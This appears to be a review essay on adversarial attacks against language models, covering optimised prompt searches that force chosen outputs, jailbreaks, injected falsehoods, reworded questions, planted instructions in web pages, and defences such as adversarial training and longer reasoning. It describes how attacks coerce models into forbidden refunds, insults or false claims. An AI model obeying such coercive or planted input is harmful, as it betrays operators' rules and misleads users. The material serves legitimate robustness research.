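Researchers can try every possible prompt only when the prompts are very short. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) report that the Falcon models have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. They tested every one-token prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model in one to four minutes on a single chip. At that speed, testing every two-token prompt would take 45 to 182 days, and there are about $10^{48}$ ten-token prompts.

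In 2023, Carlini and colleagues' text attacks were weaker than their attacks through images. Later that year, Zou and colleagues reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a stronger search for adversarial text could make post-trained models comply with requests they normally refuse. The text it found also worked on some models whose weights the search had not used.

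### Single tokens from base models

Bhargava and colleagues studied neutral targets using an idea from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with how far an input can steer a system. For a fixed piece of text $x_0$, an output is reachable if an attacker can make the model produce it after $x_0$ by putting a prompt of at most $k$ tokens in front of $x_0$. The reachable set $R^k(x_0)$ contains all such outputs.

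The researchers took excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and looked for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely to come next. The three models were base models, so safety training could not affect the attack. The targets were the token that came next in the article, the 75 tokens the model ranked as most likely, and tokens drawn evenly from the model's whole probability ranking.

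| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| Any rank | 46.42% | not tested | not tested |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they appear. A language model is trained to predict the true next token, so that token often starts near the top of the ranking. The 75 most likely tokens make up only about 0.1% of Falcon's vocabulary. The last test comes closest to "any output", and the search succeeded in under half of its cases.

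However, a token's starting rank was a poor predictor of how hard it was to force. Among the targets that the search reached in the last test, unlikely tokens needed prompts about as long as likely ones. Some of the model's least likely tokens became its most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Developers therefore can't conclude that no prompt will produce a word just because the model gives it a tiny probability in ordinary use.

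Longer prompts also helped. When the target was the true next token, the share of targets the search missed fell roughly exponentially as the limit on prompt length rose to ten tokens. Bhargava and colleagues do not know whether this pattern continues beyond that length.

### Outputs that no prompt can reach

A failed search doesn't prove that an output is unreachable, as the test on GPT-2 showed. For prompts of four or more tokens, each search on the smaller models took about two minutes and tried only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. The true share for Falcon-7b is therefore at least 46% and could be as high as 100%.

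Showing that an output is unreachable requires a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues have one for a single attention layer, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. The layer computes each token's new representation as a weighted average of contributions from the tokens around it. If the fixed text's contribution points partly away from the result the attacker wants, the prompt has to cancel that part. Each prompt token can cancel only a limited amount, which depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the size of the tokens' representations. If the part to cancel is larger than $k$ times this amount, no prompt of $k$ tokens can produce the result. For example, if that part has size 6 and each token can cancel at most 0.5, 11 tokens are too few. The theorem doesn't rule out success with 12 tokens, but it doesn't guarantee it.

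The theorem does not determine which words a whole model can produce, because a model stacks many such layers with other operations in between, and Bhargava and colleagues leave that case open. The limit per token is also loose, so a layer may be unable to produce many of the results that the theorem permits. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, describes prompt searches as giving a lower bound on the reachable set and theorems of this kind as giving an upper bound for attention. The lower bound counts words produced by a complete model, while the upper bound restricts the numbers inside one layer, so together they do not yet narrow down what a model can be made to produce.

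Counting gives a firmer limit for longer texts. A model that always writes its most likely next token gives one output for each prompt. With Falcon's vocabulary, prompts of up to ten tokens can therefore produce only about $10^{48}$ different outputs, but there are some 65,000 times as many texts of eleven tokens. More than 99.99% of those texts cannot be produced by prompts this short, regardless of the model or how good the search is.

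But nearly all of those unreachable texts are gibberish. A short prompt can produce a much longer text if the model already assigns that text a high probability. A few words, for example, can make a model recite a famous speech. An attacker with room for a longer prompt can often ask the model to repeat the text. Control is more surprising when the prompt is too short for that, when the attacker may use only certain characters, or when the model has been trained or instructed not to produce the output.

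If an attacker could feed numbers directly into the model instead of tokens, almost nothing would be out of reach. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove this using a feature of most modern language models. Each layer adds its result to its own input, and it works from a copy of that input which the model has first rescaled to a standard size. In symbols, the layer computes

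$$g(x)=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the rescaling and $f$ is what the layer has learned. Because the rescaled copy is never large, $f$ can shift the input by only a limited amount $M$. An attacker who wants the output $y$ needs an $x$ with

$$x=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The right-hand side is always within $M$ of $y$, so it maps a large enough ball of inputs into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous function of this kind maps some point to itself, and that point is the input the attacker needs. The same argument works for every layer in turn. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this by finding inputs for which GPT-2's last layer produced a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after GPT-2 was trained.

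The proof doesn't depend on what $f$ has learned, so it holds for base, post-trained and untrained models. Safety training can't remove the inputs in question as long as the design stays the same. But Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly cover prompt attacks, because the tokens in a vocabulary correspond to only a fixed set of points in a continuous space. They also don't claim that the inputs are easy to find.

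### A number, a refund and a refusal

Post-training might make a model harder to steer, since it narrows what the model normally says. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) tested this mainly on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They had its weights, and they chose it partly because Meta had trained it extensively for safety. They also gave it a system prompt that Meta later withdrew because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

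The simplest target was an arbitrary 15-digit number. The model normally begins its replies by agreeing or refusing, and its chance of writing this number unprompted was practically zero. Given an optimised prompt of 256 tokens, it wrote the number every time. The same method worked on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The prompt looks like nonsense to a person and gives no clue to the reply.

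Another target was a sentence in which a chatbot granted a customer a full refund, although its instructions forbade refunds. A third was the end-of-turn marker, which would make the model stop without replying. The researchers also restricted which tokens a prompt could contain. The table gives their success rates, which measure how much of the target text appeared in the replies, averaged over 50 attempts.

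| Target | Model | Tokens allowed in the prompt | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-digit number | Llama 2 7b | 1,582 without letters | 100% |
| 15-digit number | Llama 2 7b | 94 single characters | 31% |
| Refund | Llama 2 7b | 25,420 ordinary (ASCII) | 91–100% |
| Refund | Llama 2 7b | 1,582 without letters | 10% |
| Refund | Llama 2 70b | ordinary (ASCII) | 41% |
| End of turn | Llama 2 7b | 94 single characters | 73–100% |

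These figures measure overlap, so a rate of 31% may mean that the model wrote parts of the number in more than 31% of its replies, rather than the whole number in 31% of them.

Restricting the prompt to a set of 94 characters made the number much harder to force, but this doesn't rule out a suitable prompt. Eight characters from the set already allow more combinations than there are 15-digit numbers. The set includes letters and digits, so a prompt could even ask the model to repeat the number, though the model might not comply. The same set was enough to force the end of the turn completely in one attempt, but that target is a single token, whereas forcing the number requires getting every digit right.

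Prompts without letters worked well for producing the number but badly for producing the refund sentence. Many of the successful refund prompts contained fragments of the target sentence, which can't be written without letters. This suggests that some of the control comes from the model's ordinary tendency to reuse words from its prompt, even when they are jumbled.

It is hard to tell whether larger models resist better. Geiping and colleagues found a lower refund rate for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the small one, but they report only one prompt for the larger model's refund, and a search with random elements can produce a weak prompt by chance. Both models wrote the number every time, and Bhargava and colleagues found almost no difference between Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b.

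Geiping and colleagues also searched for prompts that made refusal as likely as possible, whatever the conversation had been about. The model then apologised in its standard wording and said it could not fulfil the request. The same kind of search can therefore push a model towards refusing as well as away from it, as one would expect if refusal were an output like any other. However, many of these prompts contained words about weapons or violence. Developers partly intend models to refuse such prompts, so refusal was an easier target than an arbitrary number. The paper gives examples of these refusals but no success rate.

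Other targets included insults and false statements. The attack controlled little beyond the opening of the reply. After producing the target text, the model often returned to its usual style, and in some cases it generated a question about why the user had said such a thing, apparently treating its own words as the user's.

A search can also meet its stated goal without giving the attacker anything useful. Geiping and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a list of standard refusal phrases unlikely. The model still refused, but in mock-Shakespearean English that contained none of those phrases. An attacker who wants specific content has to define a goal that only that content satisfies.

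### Better searches and ordinary prompts

Search methods have improved since these experiments. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents designed new search methods, starting from a library of more than thirty published ones. One test was to make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, using a prompt of 15 tokens and no other input. Random tokens have no meaning the search could exploit. A solution should exist, since 15 tokens leave room for the ten target tokens and a brief instruction to repeat them, but only one agent, GPT-5.5, came up with that idea.

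The researchers measured success by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target. After automatic tuning, the best of 25 published methods reached a loss of 1.41 on the targets used for development, and the best method designed by an agent reached about a tenth of that. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 24% and 87% for the whole target. The agents' methods also did better than the published ones on targets the agents had not seen, across five models.

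All the methods in this comparison had the same compute budget, so the gain came from better search. The five models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most about 8 billion parameters. The results therefore confirm the earlier findings on a wider range of small open models, but provide little evidence about the largest models of 2026.

In principle, the prompts can be fluent text rather than gibberish. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) also tries to make a model, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, produce an exact text. It trains a second language model to write the prompts and rewards it for making them fluent and varied.

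Models appear much less controllable in a study of ordinary prompts. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user can give a model's output a chosen property, such as a certain length or formality. They sample prompts instead of optimising them, and count a property as controllable only if it is reachable from every starting point. They conclude that current models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks".

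With Cheng and colleagues' method, a tester who divides the possible outputs into ten categories and samples 528 replies can be 95% confident of having seen every category that turns up at least 1% of the time. The method treats anything rarer as negligible, so an output that only one prompt in a billion would produce counts as unreachable for practical purposes. Bhargava and colleagues would call the same output reachable, because a single prompt is enough. Cheng and colleagues measure average-case control, while the optimised attacks measure worst-case control. A model can therefore be hard for its users to steer even though an attacker can control it.

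### Long texts and hidden weights

The evidence for control is strongest for short outputs. A search can often force a single token, and it has forced a 15-digit number. When Geiping and colleagues varied the length of the number, the length of the attack needed grew roughly in proportion, but they thought it might have to grow faster than the target. If so, the limit on how much input a model can read would also limit how long a text an attacker could force. They warn that the results were noisy and that a better search might change the relationship.

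This limit matters most for arbitrary text. Coherent text becomes easier to predict as it goes on, so an attacker who has forced its opening may get much of the rest without further effort, but forcing the start of a random string doesn't make the rest easier to produce. Even coherent text is hard to force word for word over several pages, because the model may produce a different phrasing at any point, and one difference can change the rest of the reply. The experiments on exact targets used much shorter texts.

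The strongest results also require the model's weights, which the attacker needs to compute gradients. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial service can try prompts developed on open models, which may transfer, or use a search that needs no gradients. Geiping and colleagues note that such searches are not always as powerful, although some that use the model's token probabilities are surprisingly effective. They did not test their neutral targets on a model with hidden weights.

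An attacker who wants help with a forbidden request doesn't need exact control over the output. Any wording with the right content will do, so far more outputs count as successes than when the target is a fixed number. Forcing a model to begin by agreeing takes only a few tokens, but getting correct instructions also depends on what the model knows and whether the attack has left it able to use that knowledge.

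## Does a language model's knowledge fail under the same pressure?

Programs that answer questions failed under attack years before the first chatbot jailbreaks. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested sixteen published models on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. They added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but was about someone or something else, so the right answer stayed the same. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. When the added sentence gave the shirt number of a made-up quarterback in a made-up game, one model changed its answer from John Elway to the made-up player.

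Crowd workers corrected the grammar of the added sentences and removed any that contradicted the right answer. The attacker tried up to five sentences on the model and kept the most damaging one. The models' average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. A sentence picked at random still lowered the average to about 47%, so roughly three quarters of the loss did not depend on testing sentences on the model. When the attacker could search for any ten words to add, grammatical or not, the average for four of the models fell to 6.7%.

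People did much better. Their score fell from 92.6% to 89.2% with a random sentence and to 79.5% with the worst of five. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger drop to ordinary mistakes, because if five groups answer the same question, one will probably get it wrong even without an attack. Any experiment that gives a model many chances to fail can overstate the effect of an attack in the same way.

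Unlike attacked image classifiers, which react to a change that should make no difference, these reading models failed to detect a difference that mattered. They treated a sentence with the right words as if it answered the question. The text they were given also contained the answer, so the experiment tested reading rather than memory.

### Facts recalled from training

Testing a model's memory requires asking it questions without supplying any text. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) did this in *Injecting Falsehoods*, using 3,000 general-knowledge questions from three standard collections. They imagined an attacker who intercepts a user's question and adds a sentence to it before it reaches the model. For each of seven models, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly, so every model started at 100% accuracy.

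They tried three additions: an instruction to answer wrongly, a false version of the relevant fact (such as a statement that the wrong scientist had won a Nobel Prize), and an irrelevant statement taken from another question. The attacker did no search and had one attempt at each question. The table shows accuracy under each attack, averaged over the three collections.

| Model | Instruction to answer wrongly | False fact | Irrelevant statement |
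|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.7% | 69.7% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5% | 76.3% | 66.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.6% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.0% | 49.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.3% | 35.1% | 61.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 49.7% | 30.4% | 69.7% |

The instruction lowered scores the most on average, and GPT-4o-mini was the most affected. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that this model may be very good at following instructions, in which case its low score is hardly a failure of memory. The irrelevant statement is a fairer test because it neither requests nor suggests a wrong answer. It still lowered every model's score by at least 17 points.

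Part of that loss may come from how the researchers chose the questions. A model that had guessed a few answers correctly would miss some of them if asked again, even without an attack, so a starting score of 100% overstates what it knows.

### The same question in other words

An instruction to answer wrongly changes the task, so a stricter test lets the attacker change a question's wording but not its meaning. *The Illusionist's Prompt* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy on topics such as health and law, in language that was harder to read, less formal and vaguer. The rewrites were not tuned to any particular model. GPT-4o then scored the factual errors in each answer from 0 to 10. The average rose from 2.45 to 4.13 for Gemini 2.0 and from 3.89 to 6.09 for Llama 2.

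Human judges also checked some of GPT-4o's answers and found 91.67% accurate for the original questions and 66.67% for the vaguer ones. These figures equal 11/12 and 8/12, so the sample may have been very small. Some of the rewrites may also have changed the question slightly, since they scored only 0.66 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where an identical question scores 1 and an unrelated one 0.07.

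Giving Gemini 2.0 Google search results lowered its error scores to 2.00 and 3.40, but rewriting the questions still raised its error about as much as before. If the model had merely failed to recall the facts, the search results should have helped more with the rewritten questions. It may have misunderstood those questions, although obscure questions may also produce poor search results.

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) searched for the most damaging rewording of each question. It started with 347 exam-style multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark for which all seven target models gave the right answer the highest probability. One language model proposed rewordings, and another rejected any that changed the meaning or the answer. The search kept the rewordings that made a chosen wrong answer more likely. An attack counted as successful if, at least once in 30 tries, the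 model picked a wrong option and defended it with an explanation that was false or misrepresented the question.

For Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate was 81.24% with the reworded questions and 63.52% with the originals. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 36.86% and 10.19%. Llama's most likely answer to every original question was correct, but asking the same question 30 times was still a fairly effective attack. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep giving it.

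Rewording did less harm in several subjects that rely more on recalling facts than on reasoning, such as law and philosophy. This is weak evidence that stored facts may withstand rewording better than the reasoning built on them. However, the check that rewording preserved meaning was imperfect. When two people reviewed a sample, one disagreed with about 23% of the pairs the checking model had accepted as equivalent, and the other with about 32%.

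Liang and colleagues also tried the gradient-based token search that had produced jailbreaks. It succeeded on fewer than 10% of the questions for each of the three models they report, which was worse than leaving the questions unchanged. The nonsense it added at the start made the wrong answer much less likely, and the search never fully reversed that drop. As in the test on GPT-2, the search failed even though successful attacks existed, since rewordings worked on many of the same questions.

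*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) applied a version of this search to newer commercial models. The models had to answer from a text supplied with the question, and the attacker could reword only the question. The search used the models' answers but not their weights or token probabilities. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of original questions that the model answered faithfully to the text. The second is the share that it still answered faithfully after the question was reworded without changing its meaning.

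| Model | Financial documents (FailSafeQA) | General topics (ANAH-v2) | Deliberately false texts (FaithEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% → 84% | 100% → 86% | 86% → 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98% → 72% | 100% → 78% | 84% → 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% → 72% | 100% → 76% | 72% → 22% |
| GPT-5-chat | 96% → 82% | 100% → 90% | 92% → 38% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98% → 46% | 100% → 60% | 82% → 36% |

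Every model except MiniMax M2.1 had its largest drop in the last column, but these drops are the hardest to interpret as a loss of knowledge. The texts in FaithEval deliberately contradict common knowledge, and a model passes by repeating what the text claims and fails if it gives the true answer from memory. Some of GPT-5-mini's fall from 72% to 22% could therefore come from true answers that were marked wrong.

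In the other two columns, the Gemini and GPT-5 models lost between 10 and 26 points, while MiniMax M2.1 lost 52 on the financial documents and 40 on general topics. Sharma and colleagues found no general relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability. They tested mostly small, fast models that do not reason at length before answering, and they leave open whether larger reasoning models fail the same way.

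### Average rewordings and the worst one

The worst rewording of a claim can lower a model's accuracy far more than a typical one. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) measured both effects for three models that judge whether claims are true. On FEVER, a standard collection of claims, persuasive rewording lowered accuracy by at most 13.2 points when the models had no evidence and the attacker could not see which version worked. When the attacker could pick the most damaging version of each claim, accuracy fell to 4.3% or less without evidence and to between 12.7% and 16.4% with the correct evidence.

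Guessing would also score badly on this measure, so a score of 4.3% doesn't by itself mean that the models did worse than chance. A checker that tosses a coin to label each of ten versions of a claim "true" or "false" will get all ten right for only about one claim in 1,024. The worst-case score therefore shows that the models' verdicts were inconsistent, but it doesn't measure their knowledge.

Rewording a prompt can also reduce accuracy when nobody has searched for a harmful wording. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes to the words of a prompt lowered accuracy by 6.87% for GPT-5-nano and 22.30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, relative to each model's normal accuracy. Questions designed to mislead don't always reduce accuracy, however. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) compared misleading and ordinary versions of questions about health, finance and law. The average number of correct facts in an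 answer fell from 9.28 to 8.48 for health, hardly changed for finance, and rose from 6.42 to 7.39 for law. The overall loss was not statistically significant. So models can often handle a fixed set of misleading questions, even though searching for a harmful wording of each question finds many more failures.

### Irrelevant sentences and mathematics

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might let them notice and discard a distraction. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for short, irrelevant sentences that make a model get mathematics problems wrong and aren't tailored to any one problem. To save money, they searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and then tried the sentences on more advanced ones.

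*Cats irritate reasoning models*, a heise news report, lists the stronger models as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Adding a remark about how much cats sleep to simple problems doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The other two additions were a general piece of financial advice and a question suggesting an incorrect number. With all three additions, the error rate was more than four times as high as before.

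A model can still solve most problems after a large relative increase in errors. If it normally gets 2% of problems wrong, four times as many errors would still leave it with 92% correct. This is a much smaller loss than an image classifier suffers under a standard attack, although the attackers here used the same few sentences for every problem. The result still shows that a model can fail on a problem it has the skill to solve because of a sentence that a pupil would ignore.

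### What a false answer shows about knowledge

Geiping and colleagues produced the most extreme falsehoods, using a token search to make Llama 2 7b name a television character as president of the United States and place the capital in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Without the attack, the model corrected claims of this kind. With one optimised prompt, its replies overlapped with the target text by 83% on average, and it then added false details of its own.

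A prompt does not alter a model's weights. Once the prompt is removed, the model can answer as it did before, so the attack cannot have erased the fact. During the attack, the model may have been unable to retrieve the fact. It may instead have been continuing a text in which a falsehood seemed to belong, as an actor speaks lines without believing them. Or it may have taken a false premise from the prompt and reasoned from it.

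The three attacks by Fastowski and colleagues correspond roughly to these possibilities, and they affected the models' uncertainty differently. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. These are the results for Phi-3.5-mini on TriviaQA, one of the three collections.

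| Added to the question | Accuracy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% (by selection) | 0.21 |
| Irrelevant statement | 76.4% | 0.28 |
| False fact | 30.8% | 0.19 |
| Instruction to answer wrongly | 56.8% | 0.60 |

With the false fact added, the model was wrong more than two thirds of the time but slightly more certain than usual. This would be expected if it copied the name in the false statement as its answer. The instruction to answer wrongly nearly tripled the entropy, perhaps because it rules out one answer and leaves many wrong ones to choose from.

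Across the seven models, a classifier given only these uncertainty measures could usually tell an attacked question from an ordinary one. When the attack was an instruction to answer wrongly, the classifier rated a random attacked question as more likely to be attacked than a random ordinary one about 95% of the time. The output probabilities can therefore help detect an attack, but they don't establish that the right answer was still available inside the model, because a model that had lost the fact would also be uncertain.

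Multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test than open questions. A model that does not know the answer will pick the right one of four options about 25% of the time. If a model told to answer wrongly picks it only 5% of the time, it must be using its knowledge of the right answer to avoid it. Open questions have no such baseline, because almost any answer would be wrong.

A researcher could also test whether a fact survives an attack by looking for it in the model's activations. They could train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to identify the right answer on ordinary prompts, then run it during an attack. If the probe still identified the right answer while the model wrote a false one, the attack would have changed the output without erasing the fact. If the probe failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the attack might only have changed how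 the fact was encoded, leaving it in a form the probe was not trained to detect.

A simpler test would be to ask the model, in the same conversation, whether its last statement was true. If it answered that the statement was false, that would be good evidence that it still had access to the fact. Another falsehood would prove little, because the model might only be staying consistent with the first one. Llama 2's additions to its own false story show that this can happen. Neither Fastowski and colleagues nor Geiping and colleagues report such a test, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

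A language model can fail under attack without saying anything false. Sharma and colleagues sorted the failures from their attack on commercial models into overlapping types. The model declined to answer, hedged or claimed to have too little information in 22.7% of failures, drew an invalid conclusion from the right evidence in 28.7%, and misread the text in 10.7%. A refusal to answer shows that the attack stopped the model from being useful, but it is little evidence that the model believed anything false.

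### Forced falsehoods and forced compliance

An attack can also make a model write something it appears to recognise as wrong. When Geiping and colleagues forced chat models to swear at the user, some immediately followed the insult with text disowning it. One wrote that the conversation was a safe and respectful space, and another wrote an apology and said it could not comply. Similarly, a jailbroken model might give forbidden instructions and still label the request as harmful if asked. The attack would then have changed what the model wrote without removing its ability to recognise harm.

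Other attacks may weaken the model's recognition that a request is harmful. In experiments by Ball and colleagues, successful jailbreaks pushed a model's activations back along a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The model might then have treated the request as less harmful, much as a model can accept a false statement in its prompt.

This suggests an argument in defence of jailbroken models. If we still say that a model knows who the president is after an attacker makes it name the wrong one, then an attacker who makes it give dangerous instructions has not shown that it doesn't value avoiding harm. In both cases the attacker has controlled the output, and the model may behave normally once the attack is gone.

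One reply is that knowledge doesn't have to affect what someone does, but a value that never does is hardly a value. People can know a fact without ever saying it, and they can recite a false statement in a play while still knowing the truth. But if a model is supposed to avoid helping with crimes, it fails when it helps, whatever it would say about it afterwards.

Liang and colleagues make a similar distinction when they define a successful attack. They call an instruction to answer falsely a trivial attack on knowledge, because a model that obeys is doing what the user asked. Obeying a harmful request, however, counts as a successful jailbreak, because the model was supposed to refuse.

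The reply is right about output, but it makes the two cases look more different than they are. Knowledge should also guide a model's answer when somebody asks a sincere question. A doctor who knows the correct dose but prescribes the wrong one whenever a patient mentions cats has not forgotten any medicine, but is still failing those patients. The errors caused by irrelevant sentences and reworded questions are failures of this kind. They count against a model's ability to use what it knows, even if the facts are intact. A forced false statement about the president may also count against the model's honesty, which is a value, without changing what the model knows.

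Forced actions do not all count equally against a person's values. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint may be honest, but one who hands it over because a stranger tells a flimsy story has shown poor judgement or weak principles, since resisting such stories is part of the job. Similarly, a model that gives dangerous instructions because the user calls them research has failed at something its training was meant to teach. It is less clear what to conclude when the model gives the same instructions after 256 tokens of optimised nonsense, which offer it no reason to comply and resemble a drug more than a temptation.

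Values are supposed to control what a model does, so forced compliance can count against a model's values in a way that reciting a falsehood does not count against its knowledge. Forced compliance most directly shows that the values did not control the model under a particular kind of pressure. The model may still have the values, just as a model that gets a reworded question wrong may still know the fact. A fair comparison would therefore have to use the closest counterpart to a jailbreak, which is a sincere question that the model normally answers correctly but gets wrong under attack.

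## How much does the cost of causing a failure vary?

Almost every learned system that researchers have seriously attacked fails on some input, so knowing that such an input exists does little to distinguish one system from another. The effort needed to find one varies far more, as the attacks on image classifiers and KataGo showed.

Passwords and encryption keys are also inputs that defeat a system's protection, and the time needed to guess them is easy to calculate. A program that tries 100 codes a second gets through every four-digit PIN in under two minutes. A 128-bit encryption key, the shortest that the Advanced Encryption Standard allows, has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying half of them would take about five billion billion years. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that formal definitions of security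 usually cover every attacker within some limit on computation. These definitions allow breaking inputs to exist.

The same idea gives a graded measure for learned systems. Write $c(a)$ for the cost of an attack $a$ and $s(a)$ for the share of cases in which it succeeds. The cost of breaking the system in at least a share $\tau$ of cases is then

$$C(\tau)=\min\{\,c(a) : s(a)\ge\tau\,\},$$

the price of the cheapest attack that works often enough. Nobody can try every attack, so the cheapest one found so far gives only an upper limit on $C(\tau)$. A system that looks expensive to break may simply not have met a good attacker yet. The price also comes in different units, such as computation, queries or hours of an expert's time, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into another.

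### Model size and adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how the effort needed to cause a failure changes as language models grow. They took models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters from two openly available families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and trained them as classifiers. The six tasks included spotting spam, recognising positive film reviews and deciding which of two words is longer. The researchers also tried to make Qwen2.5's chat versions comply with requests that these models would normally refuse.

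Each attack added a short string of tokens to the input. The first picked the tokens at random, the second used the gradient search that Zou and colleagues developed for jailbreaks, and the third searched without gradients. An attack counted as successful only if the model had answered correctly before the string was added.

Among models without safety training, larger ones were often but not always harder to break. On film reviews, the gradient search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no clear difference. Ordinary accuracy did little to predict how easily a model could be broken, since even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of unattacked emails correctly.

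The chat models did become steadily more robust with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because these models had received safety training and larger models learn more from each example of it.

Extra computation helped the attacker much more predictably than extra model size helped the defender. Attack success rose smoothly as the search ran longer, for both model families and all the attacks. Larger models took more total computation to attack, but mainly because each query to a larger model takes more computation.

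Adversarial training made a bigger difference than model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, then trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacker's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same level of robustness.

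The protection carried over to some new attacks. Models trained against the gradient search also resisted the weaker search without gradients. When the attacker put the string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the string came at the beginning, no model reliably kept its robustness. The low success rates after training therefore apply to attacks fairly similar to those used in training.

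To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues held the attacker's success rate on the spam task at 2% and measured how much computation the attacker needed, $A$, as the defender spent more on adversarial training, $D$. The relationship was roughly

$$A\propto D^{k},\qquad k<1,$$

for every model size they studied. If $k$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent a hundred times as much would raise the attacker's costs only tenfold. But the balance shifted towards the defender as the models grew. If that trend continued, a large enough model would eventually cost more to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation from classifiers and one kind of defence, and Howe and colleagues present it as a possibility.

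The slope also doesn't account for how often each side must spend computation. For one Pythia model on the spam task, adversarial training used 0.001% of the computation spent on pretraining. It reduced the success rate of an attack that used a tenth as much computation per email from 50% to under 10%. The defender trains only once, so an attacker who has to run a new attack for each email has spent as much as the defender after ten emails. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker finds a single string that works on every email.

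### Longer reasoning

A model's size is fixed once training ends, but a reasoning model can spend more or less computation on each answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied this amount for two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In one group of tests, the models had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker could fill with any text. The attacker tried to make them answer 42, or the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer.

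Longer attack texts succeeded more often, but for any fixed length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. At the lowest reasoning settings, a little more reasoning sometimes helped the attacker, probably because multiplying the right answer by seven, as the attack required, also takes some computation. Longer reasoning also protected a model that answered questions from web pages containing planted instructions.

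Longer reasoning gave much less protection against requests for harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues let an automated attacker reword such requests freely, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. They attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. If the attacker removes any sign of bad intent, the policy may allow an answer that an automated grader still marks as relevant to the original harmful request. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time to think but cannot make a vague one precise. Some of the measured successes may therefore have given the attacker relevant information without breaking OpenAI's policy.

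People searching for attacks by hand also kept succeeding. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Moving from the lowest level to the highest therefore roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, a small gain compared with the mathematics tests, where success rates were near zero.

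One attacker could feed the model optimised numbers in place of tokens. With no limit on the size or quantity of those numbers, the attacker soon succeeded almost every time. Users of a commercial service cannot do this, but they can try to make the model reason less. One prompt written for that purpose worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

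Whether longer reasoning helps also depends on whether the attacker can see it. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that more reasoning made smaller open models more robust when the attacker saw only the final answer, but consistently made them less robust when the attacker could see the intermediate steps. One possible reason is that each step is another chance to reveal something the attacker wants. If each step had an independent 1% chance of doing so, a hundred steps would reveal something 63% of the time, even if the final answer was a refusal.

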